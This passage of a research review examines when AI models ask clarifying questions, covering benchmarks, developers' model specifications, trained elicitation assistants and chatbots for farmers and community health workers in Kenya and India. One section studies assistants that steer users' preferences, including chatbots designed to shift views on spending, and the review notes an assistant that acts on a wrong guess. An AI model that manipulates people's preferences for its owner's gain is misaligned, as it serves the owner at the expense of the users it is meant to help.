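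Raters may also mark questions down because they delay the answer, but none of these studies recorded how raters reacted to questions.

A study by Huang and colleagues adds to the evidence that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give no credit for asking a clarifying question. They used a language model to look for underspecified questions in four widely used benchmarks. It flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each, even though every question has a fixed answer. One asks "Who is the richest club in the championship?" GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key has Manchester City, and a model that asked "Which championship?" would have earned no marks.

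Those percentages are rough. The flagging model matched existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of its choices look wrong. It flagged a question about a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811, who can only be Franz Liszt, because sources disagree about what killed his father. When a model rewrote underspecified questions to make them clear, scores usually rose, by 20 points for GPT-4o on one benchmark. But the rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so these gains are the most that clearer questions could add. The study shows that these benchmarks would penalise asking, but it does not show that models stopped asking because developers used the benchmarks.

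The strongest evidence is about how the immediate situation affects whether a model asks questions, because researchers could change the situation while keeping the model the same. Attaching documents made models ask fewer questions, and telling them to ask led to some questions. A developer can therefore change some of this behaviour through the model's instructions, but instructions alone may not help a model that fails to notice what is missing.

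### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025 the default had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

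A later version, from OpenAI (2025), considers assistants that act on a user's behalf. For example, an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. Under the rule, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask "as appropriate". This leaves the model to decide when to ask, but directs it to the actions that a wrong guess would affect.

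The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. This guidance relies on models inferring needs that the user has not stated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in practice, so OpenAI's general position on asking clarifying questions has probably not changed much.

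Context could help people who say little. If an assistant remembered that a user had mentioned falling off a ladder last month, it could bring up the fall when he asks about his headache. But a new user who sends a two-line message gives the assistant almost no context, so it still needs to ask a question.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but warns that Claude might not always live up to it. OpenAI's models may also fall short of OpenAI's rules. In Su and Cardie's test, none of the six OpenAI models asked for clarification on even 1% of the ambiguous questions, although some of the models were older than the rule and the prompt demanded an answer.

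### The burden of a question

Models that asked for clarification whenever a request seemed ambiguous would be tiresome. If GPT-4o had done so on Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions, it would have asked about 462 of the 575 ambiguous ones and 263 of the 425 clear ones, so more than a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. Many of the others would not have been worth asking either, because the answer must be able to improve the outcome enough to justify the user's effort in giving it.

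That effort is greatest for the people who most need help. The woman in Denmark has to read the question in a language she barely knows and then find more words for her reply. A vague question such as "Could you give me more details?" leaves her to work out what to say, whereas she could answer "Did it start suddenly?" with one word.

Failing to ask can also burden the user. Wen and colleagues point out that a layperson may discover what was missing only after reading a long report, and must then work out how it differs from what they wanted and start again. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. In an example from Sikes and Sreedharan, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, meaning at the end of the month and by credit card. Without asking, the chatbot pays at once from the current account, and the customer ends up with overdraft fees.

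When a mistake is easy to correct, an assistant can answer at once and state its assumptions. Wen and colleagues found that agents' scores often fell further when they stated an assumption than when they did not notice that anything was missing. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and any guess is likely to fail on those questions. The result therefore does not show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. The test also scored only the first report, so it did not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can then correct it.

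For the man with the ladder, stating an assumption may work better than asking an open question. If the assistant writes "I'm assuming you haven't hit your head in the past few months," he learns that a fall matters. This only works if the assistant thinks of head injuries and he reads the sentence, so the assistant should put it at the start of the answer, in plain words. If the headache is sudden and extreme, the assistant should give the emergency advice first and not rely on the person to correct an assumption.

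The tenant with the damp flat is harder to help this way. If the assistant writes "I'm assuming you want repairs" and attaches a finished letter, the tenant may send it without considering a lower rent or a move.

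## Experiments with assistants built to draw out what users want

Models often answer unclear requests without asking for clarification, so researchers have built assistants that try to find out what a person wants before or while helping. Most of these assistants learned from simulated users, many of which have an answer ready when the assistant asks a question. How much the assistants can help real people depends on whether those people also have answers ready.

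### Early methods

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they called GATE. The model asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. The remaining participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then gave their opinion on new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those opinions from what each person had told it. Each of the 388 participants covered one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

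Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. People also found answering these questions or judging examples less mentally demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

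*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) changed how the model was trained, whereas GATE changed only its instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters judge one reply at a time. In their method, the rater answers the assistant's question and sees its next reply before deciding which approach was better.

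Suppose ten people ask who won the football final, six meaning soccer and four meaning American football. An answer about soccer satisfies six of them. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all ten, so asking is the better choice. If all ten mean soccer, asking and answering do equally well, and the method breaks the tie in favour of answering.

Zhang and colleagues simulated raters using real questions for which people had recorded several valid answers. In three small models, their training method scored 4% to 5% higher than ordinary preference learning on a measure of how well the answers covered what different users meant. This fits their explanation, but they did not test how human raters react to clarifying questions.

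In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant by simulating the next few turns of conversation after each reply it might give and scoring the result. The score rewarded success at the task and an engaging conversation, and penalised length. In a trial, 201 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Telling the untrained model to ask questions made people slower, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

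Training made CollabLLM ask for clarification more often, even when it didn't need to. In a test on unfamiliar material, it did so for about 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, and for about 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

To train an assistant to ask questions with a high value of information, M R and colleagues needed to know exactly what each request left out, so they created incomplete requests from complete ones:

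1. They start with a long description of a photograph. A language model splits it into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. They hide between one and 15 details, with important details more likely to be hidden. A model writes a short, natural request from the rest.
3. The assistant sees only this request. It questions a simulated user, who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
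4. The assistant writes the best description it can, and another model checks which of the hidden details are in it.

The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers:

$$r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y)$$

Here *k* is the number of hidden details and *y* is the final description. The check *χ* equals 1 if a detail appears in the description and 0 otherwise.

The assistant attempts each request 32 times. If it recovers five of ten details on average and seven in one attempt, that attempt scores 0.2 above average, and training makes the questions asked in that attempt more likely. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request tends to appear in most attempts, so recovering it earns little credit.

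The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask any questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. Trained versions that could choose when to stop asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details than when the number of questions was fixed. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could run out of patience, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

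They then tested the patient-trained assistant on 76 people, who completed 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then made an image from the assistant's final description. Each participant used the trained assistant for half of their sessions and the untrained one for the other half.

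| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 194 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the target after the conversation, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. Training roughly doubled both gains, but they remained small. The study did not measure whether people were more satisfied with the pictures.

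People answered fewer questions but had more to read and write. After allowing for differences between conversations, each question was about 21 words longer with the trained assistant, and each answer about 17 words longer. The trained assistant also seems to have asked fewer yes-or-no questions. That may suit native English speakers like these participants, whose first requests were typically 74 words long, but the woman in Denmark might prefer five short questions to three long ones.

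A more basic limitation is that participants were matching a reference image they could see throughout, so they knew the target and could find the answer to almost any question about it. The study shows that good questions help people who know what they want but have left some of it out of their request. It provides little evidence about the man who fell off a ladder, who has nothing to show him that the fall matters, and none about the tenant, who has no target yet. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences may be uncertain or change.

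### Finding a preference and using it

An assistant can also ask a good question and then fail to act on the answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users who had fixed preferences but mentioned them only when asked. Four models had up to ten turns to give a personalised answer or summary, or 20 turns to guess an object in 20 Questions.

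Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the subject and the number of hidden preferences. When there were three hidden preferences, all the models succeeded on about 90% of medical questions but on at most about half of shopping questions.

In one case, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini started with general questions and uncovered this preference with its third. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and uncovered it with its fifth. Across the personalised answers, the most common errors were forgetting or contradicting a preference the user had already revealed, and following it only in part. Counting the questions asked, or even the preferences uncovered, would have missed these errors. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may well retain more of what users reveal.

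### Simulated users who have not decided

In all these simulations, the user knew the answer to any reasonable question. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated users whose wants become clear only during the conversation.

Each simulated user has a hierarchy of wants, from vague to specific. For a story, one branch might lead from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". At first the user can state only the wants they have discovered, which are some of the vaguer ones. If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user cannot say. If it suggests a cat, or writes a draft that includes one, the user recognises the want and can state it from then on. A near miss, such as a dog in the story, may also bring the user closer to realising that they want a cat. The researchers built these hierarchies by having a language model list the features of a finished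 story, article or drawing and then make the list vaguer in stages.

The reward for each reply is

$$R=\left(\lvert I_{t+1}\rvert-\lvert I_t\rvert\right)-\min\bigl(\lambda\max(0,n-\tau),\,1\bigr)$$

The first part counts the wants that the user discovers because of the reply, and *I* is the set of wants discovered so far. The second part is a penalty that grows at rate *λ* once the reply's length *n* exceeds an allowance *τ*. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a long reply that uncovers two wants still scores higher than a short one that uncovers none.

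Kim and colleagues trained two small models this way and tested them in simulated five-turn conversations. The table shows the percentage of wants that users discovered, excluding those that all or none of the models uncovered.

| Assistant | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, told to help users discover wants | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
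| Llama, trained as CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, trained as DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, told to help users discover wants | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained as DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama in all three tasks because it had learned to ask clarifying questions that these users could not answer. Llama also asked such questions when told to help, while Qwen responded to the same instructions by offering concrete options. But one version of Qwen that tended to offer options turn after turn scored only 34.9 in creative writing. The best version in that task switched between offering alternatives and developing a single draft.

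These scores partly reflect the rules of the simulation. The researchers decided that suggesting a cat would work and that asking "What type of pet?" would not, so the scores cannot show that real people discover what they want this way. However, the trained Llama also beat CollabLLM in a version of CollabLLM's document-editing test, where the simulated user already knows everything it wants. Learning to offer options had apparently not made the model worse at helping users who knew what they wanted.

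The study also included 75 real people, who wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. They had no target to match, unlike the people describing photographs. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model told to explore. If the groups had 25 people each, as these percentages suggest, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

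Some participants felt that DiscoverLLM anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it removed an idea it had been asked to adjust. All the participants spoke English as their first language and used AI at work at least once a week, so they were very different from the users who have the most trouble with chatbots.

### When options need explaining

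Someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to choose even when the right option is on the screen. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a beginner buying hiking boots, who may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. Asking "What lug depth would you like?" would achieve nothing, and showing two boots might not reveal why the difference matters, so the shopper needs an explanation first.

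In one study, 25 people shopped for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Afterwards, they stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it does not show whether people would have kept these preferences when buying a real sweater.

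The features that needed explaining also differed from person to person, so an assistant cannot simply explain every technical term and ask directly about everything else.

Saracay and colleagues then built a simulated shop where an assistant talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five products. The shopper has to recognise the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper develop them, the shopper chose the right product only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models they tested exceeded 56% with fashion, films or books.

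Part of the problem was that assistants left out or misdescribed important features in their recommendations and did too little to expand what the shopper knew. As in the Oxford trial, having the right item on a list did little to help people who could not tell it from the others.

### Asking people about their own health

Google tested its "Wayfinding AI" on people with real health questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with 163 people in the United States. The researchers refined the assistant between studies, and some of the most useful findings came from the earlier, smaller ones.

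The first study compared an assistant that answered at once with one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of ten people preferred the one that asked questions first. In the second, the assistant gave longer answers with questions at the end or in the middle. Only one of ten people answered these questions directly. Others did not notice them or did not think they needed to reply, and one described them as rhetorical. The third study, with 12 people, put the answer in a separate column so that the questions appeared by themselves in the main conversation. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column.

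According to Google's account of the research (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025), the final version asked up to three questions at each turn, gave its best answer so far, and told the user how their latest reply had changed that answer. This design suits urgent cases better than withholding the answer for several turns.

In the fourth study, 130 people each discussed their own health question with both the Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on. They used the two in random order and were not told which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for Gemini.

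When participants rated each assistant separately, they were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it understood their goal, how well it tailored its answers and how efficiently it gave them useful information. When they compared the two directly, they preferred it on the first four of these, but showed no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use, which assistant better helped them achieve their goal or which they would use next time. Many people apparently liked the questions but weren't sure they wanted another conversation of that kind.

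Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted 4.96 turns on average with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. For other health questions, such as how to manage a known condition, the difference was not statistically significant. This makes sense, since someone asking what a vaccine protects against has probably given all the information needed to answer.

The study measured how helpful people found the assistant, but did not check whether they identified the right condition or chose the right care. An assistant that asks many relevant questions may seem thorough even when its conclusion is wrong. But the Wayfinding AI collects the kind of information that people in the Oxford trial left out, so it could plausibly improve decisions too. A trial like Oxford's would test whether it does.

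Only the Wayfinding AI used the two-column layout, so some of its advantage may come from the layout helping people notice the questions. An ordinary model might gain from the same layout. Most of the 130 participants had a degree, and 61% felt extremely confident about filling in medical forms. People who find such forms difficult might gain more from the questions, or might find three questions and a column of text too much to take in.

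### What each format demands of the user

The experiments used several ways to draw out a want, and each puts a different burden on the user.

| Format | What the user has to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Know the answer and find the words for it | The user lacks the words or the facts, or has not decided |
| Yes-or-no question | Understand one suggestion and accept or reject it | The assistant never suggests the right thing |
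| Multiple choice | Compare a few options and pick one | The right option is missing or needs explaining |
| Example | React to something concrete | The feature that matters is not visible in the example |
| Draft | Read it all and notice what is wrong or missing | Reading is hard, or the user cannot spot the mistake |

Further down the table, users generally have less to come up with themselves and more to take in. This suits people who read better than they write, but it works poorly for people with low literacy, who may find a short open question easier than three paragraphs of options, particularly if they can answer aloud.

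*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared prompts in which people described their preferences with choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted preferences as well as a written prompt did, mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words (the expression barrier). People also misjudged which method worked better for them and often picked the less accurate one. An assistant that lets users decide how to convey their preferences may therefore leave some of them with the less accurate method.

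Showing concrete items too early may not help. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies from a product recommendation system. They mostly preferred questions about general features early in a conversation and specific items only later. This seems to conflict with DiscoverLLM, which shows options to people who cannot answer questions, but the participants were judging replies in prepared scenarios, and a question about price or size is easy to answer even for someone who has decided nothing else. An assistant could start with a few such questions and switch to examples as soon as the user says "I'm not sure".

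Drafts work well for people who can criticise them. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let simulated users comment on a draft summary as well as answer questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%. These users knew exactly what they wanted and kept giving useful feedback, which the researchers consider unrealistic for most people. An undecided tenant might do better with two short draft letters, one asking for repairs and one asking for a lower rent, and would at least see that there is a decision to make.

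The best way to question users probably depends on the person as well as the task. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that responses to different ways of questioning varied more between users than between tasks. The evidence is thin, and only three people took part in the multi-day follow-up. Still, the finding fits the sweater study, where one shopper could answer a question that another needed explained.

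### Does helping someone form a want also steer it?

If people form some preferences while answering questions, an assistant that helps them decide also influences what they decide. A tenant who sees repairs, a lower rent and moving out presented as equal options may end up wanting something different from a tenant who sees a finished letter about repairs. The assistant could then report that it did what the tenant wanted, even though it had helped shape what they wanted.

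Chatbots can change people's preferences when their designers intend it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested one chatbot that tried to increase support for defence spending and another that tried to reduce it. Preferences moved in opposite directions, while views on other spending, such as schools and crime prevention, showed no such effect. An assistant that tries to help has no such instructions, but it still chooses which options to show, and a narrow selection could influence many people in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that their models' options often lacked variety, and one participant called them "a bit standardised". They also cite earlier research showing that people struggle to move away from a complete, polished result, which suggests that a finished draft could steer people more than a rough list.

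Ordinary questioning may do little to steer people's opinions. Li and colleagues tested for steering by comparing the opinions of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. Similar shares of both groups answered "yes" to each test case. This is reassuring about brief conversations on articles, email addresses and stolen bread. But the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and writing a paragraph may itself shape what people think. The interviews also lasted only five minutes and did not involve a decision with consequences, such as leaving a home.

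Kim and colleagues defend their method differently, arguing that it helps people discover wants they are already inclined to have. In the simulation this is true by design, because the hierarchy of wants is fixed and the assistant gets no reward for persuading a user to want something outside it. They acknowledge that real people may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence. In their study with real people, only four of 75 conversations contained a clear reversal of an earlier preference. This shows that people were consistent during the conversation, but people the assistant had steered early on could be just as consistent.

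M R and colleagues point out that an assistant also influences the outcome when it doesn't ask, because it fills gaps with its own assumptions, which may include stereotypes. They also cite research in which irrelevant nudges easily swayed AI agents choosing between similar products, but had less effect when the agents had an explicit profile of the user. An assistant acting for the tenant without knowing the tenant's views may follow whatever its training or a website's design makes prominent.

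This last reply seems the most convincing. Every response to an undecided user influences the outcome, so the risk of steering is a better reason to question people carefully than to let the assistant decide. That risk is greatest when the assistant's owner gains from the answer. For example, a shop's assistant could explain only the features on which the shop's products do well, and customers might leave with sincere preferences that suit the shop.

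Developers could measure steering by randomly varying the order and wording of options and checking whether similar users end up wanting different things. They could also ask people a week later whether they still agree with their choice. Some influence is welcome, as when the man with the ladder learns that a fall can matter weeks later and so has a good reason to want different advice. But if the tenant's choice depends on which letter came first, the assistant has more reason to show the options again in a different order before sending anything.

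## Services in use among people with little schooling or little-supported languages

Most of the people who tried these experimental assistants wrote English fluently, and many had degrees. Charities and governments have deployed chatbots for farmers and village health workers in Kenya and India, including people who read with difficulty or speak languages that models handle badly. These deployments show how problems such as noisy phone lines and local words with two spellings affect chatbots in practice. But few of these services have been compared with a control group, so it is harder to tell whether they help their users.

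### A question about beans

The Gates Foundation funded the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), and the German development agency GIZ ran it. From late 2023 to early 2025, five teams built farm-advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, mainly for women and for farmers with little literacy or digital skill. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows an example question through such a service. A woman in Embu County, Kenya, is waiting for late rains. She phones, says in Swahili that she grows beans in Embu, and asks when to plant them.

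1. A speech recogniser turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation program turns the text into English.
3. Another program labels the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast.
4. A language model finds planting advice in a library of vetted farming documents and writes an answer to suit the forecast.
5. The translation program turns the answer into Swahili.
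6. A speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud.

In the example, the farmer hears the reply within five to eight seconds. Real services struggled to be that quick. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, which is still a long silence on the phone.

This farmer also makes her question easier to answer by naming her crop and county. If she had only asked when to plant, the service would have needed to get both facts another way before choosing a forecast or a planting calendar. Collis and colleagues list the ability to ask users for missing information among the improvements they still want from language models.

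### Where the meaning gets lost

Suppose that speech recognition, translation into English and translation back each preserve the meaning 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the meaning survives all three steps about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real service.

The AIEP teams saw small errors grow as a query passed from one program to the next. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum", which the software transcribed as a similar-sounding Hindi word. The translation program turned that word into "mosquitoes", so the search looked for the wrong thing. The Hindi word for paddy has two spellings, and two of the best translation programs translated some variants as "money". A farmer who types in English avoids both the transcription and translation errors.

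Joining two programs can also create errors that neither makes alone. For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, three organisations collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained a speech recogniser on the 76 hours they had checked. It was the best Gikuyu recogniser available at the time, but results were much poorer once they connected it to translation software. A likely cause is a small mark over the letters *i* and *u*, which different programs write differently. Gikuyu speakers can understand the text either way, but the translation programs produced quite different sentences depending on the mark. Here, multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would overestimate how often the combined system succeeds.

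Newer models can take in speech directly, or reason in Swahili or Hindi without a separate translation step, which removes some of these joins. Collis and colleagues report that models such as GPT-5 do better on some tasks in some, but not all, of these languages. Performance can also drop sharply from one language to a neighbouring one. In Ali, Khan and colleagues' *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a study of a farm chatbot in Pakistan, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 scored 0.81 out of 1 for translations into Urdu and zero for Punjabi. GPT-4o scored 0.83 and 0.75. Testing Llama only in Urdu, the national language, would not have revealed its failure in Punjabi.

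### What satisfaction scores leave out

Farmers liked the AIEP services. A survey asked more than 800 of them how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The *net promoter score* is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The services averaged a score of 60, compared with 26 for digital farm services in Kenya generally and 40 in Bihar.

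Yet 33% of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. The sample was also better educated than smallholders usually are, since 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification. The share who struggled was probably higher among the farmers the project was meant for.

One of the five services, FarmerChat, now has its own survey. Digital Green, the non-profit organisation that built it, offers advice by text, voice and picture, and has over a million users across several countries. For 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), researchers phoned 450 randomly chosen users in Kenya. The overall net promoter score was 63, but women and men differed:

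| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Net promoter score | 75 | 57 |
| Said the app met all their farming needs | 51% | 37% |
| Found all the information easy to understand | 58% | 66% |
| Asked for simpler language | 18% | 10% |
| First heard of the app through training | 42% | 15% |

The women were happier with the app even though fewer of them understood everything in it. In-person training may have earned their trust. Satisfaction can also be high because people have nothing to compare a service with. 83% of these farmers had never used anything like FarmerChat, and they reported fewer problems than those who had.

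Nearly all of them (94%) said the app had answered their question completely. But people can only notice that an answer is incomplete if they have some idea of what it should contain. The man who fell off a ladder, for example, might be just as pleased with a clear reply about painkillers.

A survey of users also leaves out people who never managed to use the service. Of the Kenyan farmers in this survey, 51% had been to university or a polytechnic, and 1% had no schooling. When asked which features were most useful, 80% named text search and 19% named voice search. But Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early findings from user tests in India and Kenya, in which voice was particularly important for farmers with less education.

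Stricter-sounding measures can have the same weakness. 60 Decibels counts 61% of FarmerChat's users as "meaningful users", compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27% for digital farm services. This count is based entirely on farmers' opinions, since to qualify they had to be very likely to recommend the app and say that it met most or all of their needs and had given them a much better season. Download counts are even less informative. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), a voice and text chatbot in the state of Maharashtra passed three million downloads within a few months, which shows demand for advice but not its quality.

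### From the question to the field

60 Decibels also tried to find out what farmers did with the advice. Its interviewers could see each farmer's last three questions to FarmerChat, but not the replies. They asked whether the farmer remembered the question and what the farmer had done as a result. Analysts then compared these accounts with FarmerChat's replies.

Nearly all the farmers remembered at least one question, 66% said they had acted on a reply, and 49% described an action that matched the reply at least partly. Of the accounts that analysts compared with the replies, a fifth did not match at all. In one case, the app recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies and the farmer bought pesticide. These comparisons are better evidence than a satisfaction score, because a farmer who only wanted to please the interviewer would have had trouble guessing the advice. But they still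 rely on what farmers say they did, and a match does not show that the advice was good.

One farmer asked FarmerChat, "What natural remedies can I try for my cow's ear issue?", without saying what was wrong with the ear. How people phrase a question may also depend on their age. *AgAsk* (2022) describes earlier research with 100 Tanzanian farmers, in which most under 40 preferred short text-message queries, while older farmers preferred full questions.

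Many FarmerChat users describe symptoms or send a photograph, then ask about treatment. A photograph helps only if the software recognises what it shows. One woman sent a picture of a diseased avocado, and the only reply was that the app did not cover avocados.

Sensors can go further by supplying facts that the farmer may not know are relevant. Ali and colleagues' chatbot receives readings from soil probes and can warn a cotton grower, without being asked, that the field is too dry and no rain is coming. This is one of the few designs here that address a knowledge barrier without asking the user anything. The entry cost was $140 for one sensor and its base station. Only five people took part in the pilot, so it cannot show whether harvests improve.

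### When the bot has no answer

India has nearly a million ASHAs, community health workers who each serve about 1,000 people after three or four weeks of initial training. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) gave 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and answered from official health guidance. The 18 they interviewed had all been to school, and six had degrees, but three had left before the tenth grade and some had difficulty typing or reading Hindi.

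Over 107 days, the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. They typed 251, recorded 470 as voice messages, and sent the other 1,040 by tapping a related question that the bot had suggested. Some said they would have found such questions hard to put together themselves, and one came across the word "toxoplasmosis" this way. Suggested questions make it easier to ask, but they also make the logs a poor record of what the ASHAs wanted to know, because the bot wrote well over half the messages. One enthusiastic user sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total.

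When the bot could not find an answer in its documents, it replied "I don't know" and passed the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise the ASHAs. If at least three nurses agreed on an answer, the bot sent it back. The nurses reached agreement on only 19 of the 264 clinical questions the bot could not answer. Those answers took about 59 hours on average to arrive, by which time the ASHAs had usually looked elsewhere.

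The nurses had little reason to take part. Nobody paid them, some found the questions too basic, and some feared that others would judge them for not knowing an answer. No expert could have answered some of the questions as written. For example, one user asked for a dose without saying whether the patient was the mother or her newborn. A nurse could have resolved this with one follow-up question, but the system had no way to send it.

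Speech recognition caused some of the confusion. It turned BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", and a nurse ignored the question because she assumed it was about a vaccine she didn't know. When "weight" became "devotional song", nurses listened to the original recording and answered correctly. The language model could sometimes correct these errors by itself. After a question about a newborn's slow breathing became one about a slow mother-in-law, the bot pointed out the likely error and answered about breathing. These corrections were possible because the service kept the recording and gave the model the original Hindi as well as the English translation.

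If the bot failed to answer a voice message, it also showed the ASHA what it had heard so that she could try again. This showed some ASHAs how often it misheard them. One who mostly used voice decided to ask her nurse about vaccines instead, in case a misunderstanding led her to give the wrong one. Her trust in the bot fell, but her decision was reasonable. A caller who hears only a confident answer about mosquitoes gets no such warning. A phone service could provide one by reading the question back before answering.

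### People in between

Many people who will never use these chatbots receive their advice through someone else. An ASHA visiting an anaemic woman asked the bot which foods would help and passed on the answer. Another played 16 or 17 colleagues a reply about protecting newborns from heat. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Digital Green first introduced FarmerChat through more than 5,000 government farm advisers in five Indian states, who often come from the same communities as the farmers.

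An adviser who visits the field can do much of what the assistant cannot. A farmer who doesn't know what is wrong with her maize can show it to the adviser, who can see the holes in the leaves and type a better question than she would have. The adviser can also explain the reply in the farmer's dialect and notice if she looks confused.

But an intermediary can also keep users from asking a question, and usage logs don't record the questions they never send. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the bot would read it. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but didn't, because she feared that someone would trace the question to her and that the woman's family would suffer.

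Privacy from supervisors can make it easier for health workers to admit mistakes, but it can also hide bad advice. One ASHA had given two babies each other's vaccines and felt unable to ask a nurse or doctor what to do. She asked the bot, which told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and did not make the repeated visits she would otherwise have made to check on the babies. If the advice had been wrong, her supervisor might never have known.

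It can also become unclear whose wishes the assistant is serving. Two women were afraid that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile. Their ASHA asked the bot about it and showed them its reply, which said that the side effects were temporary, and both came for the injection the next morning. If the reply was accurate and they understood it, it probably helped them make an informed choice. But the ASHA asked the question, and she wanted to persuade them. An assistant could do what an intermediary wants without serving the person she is there to help.

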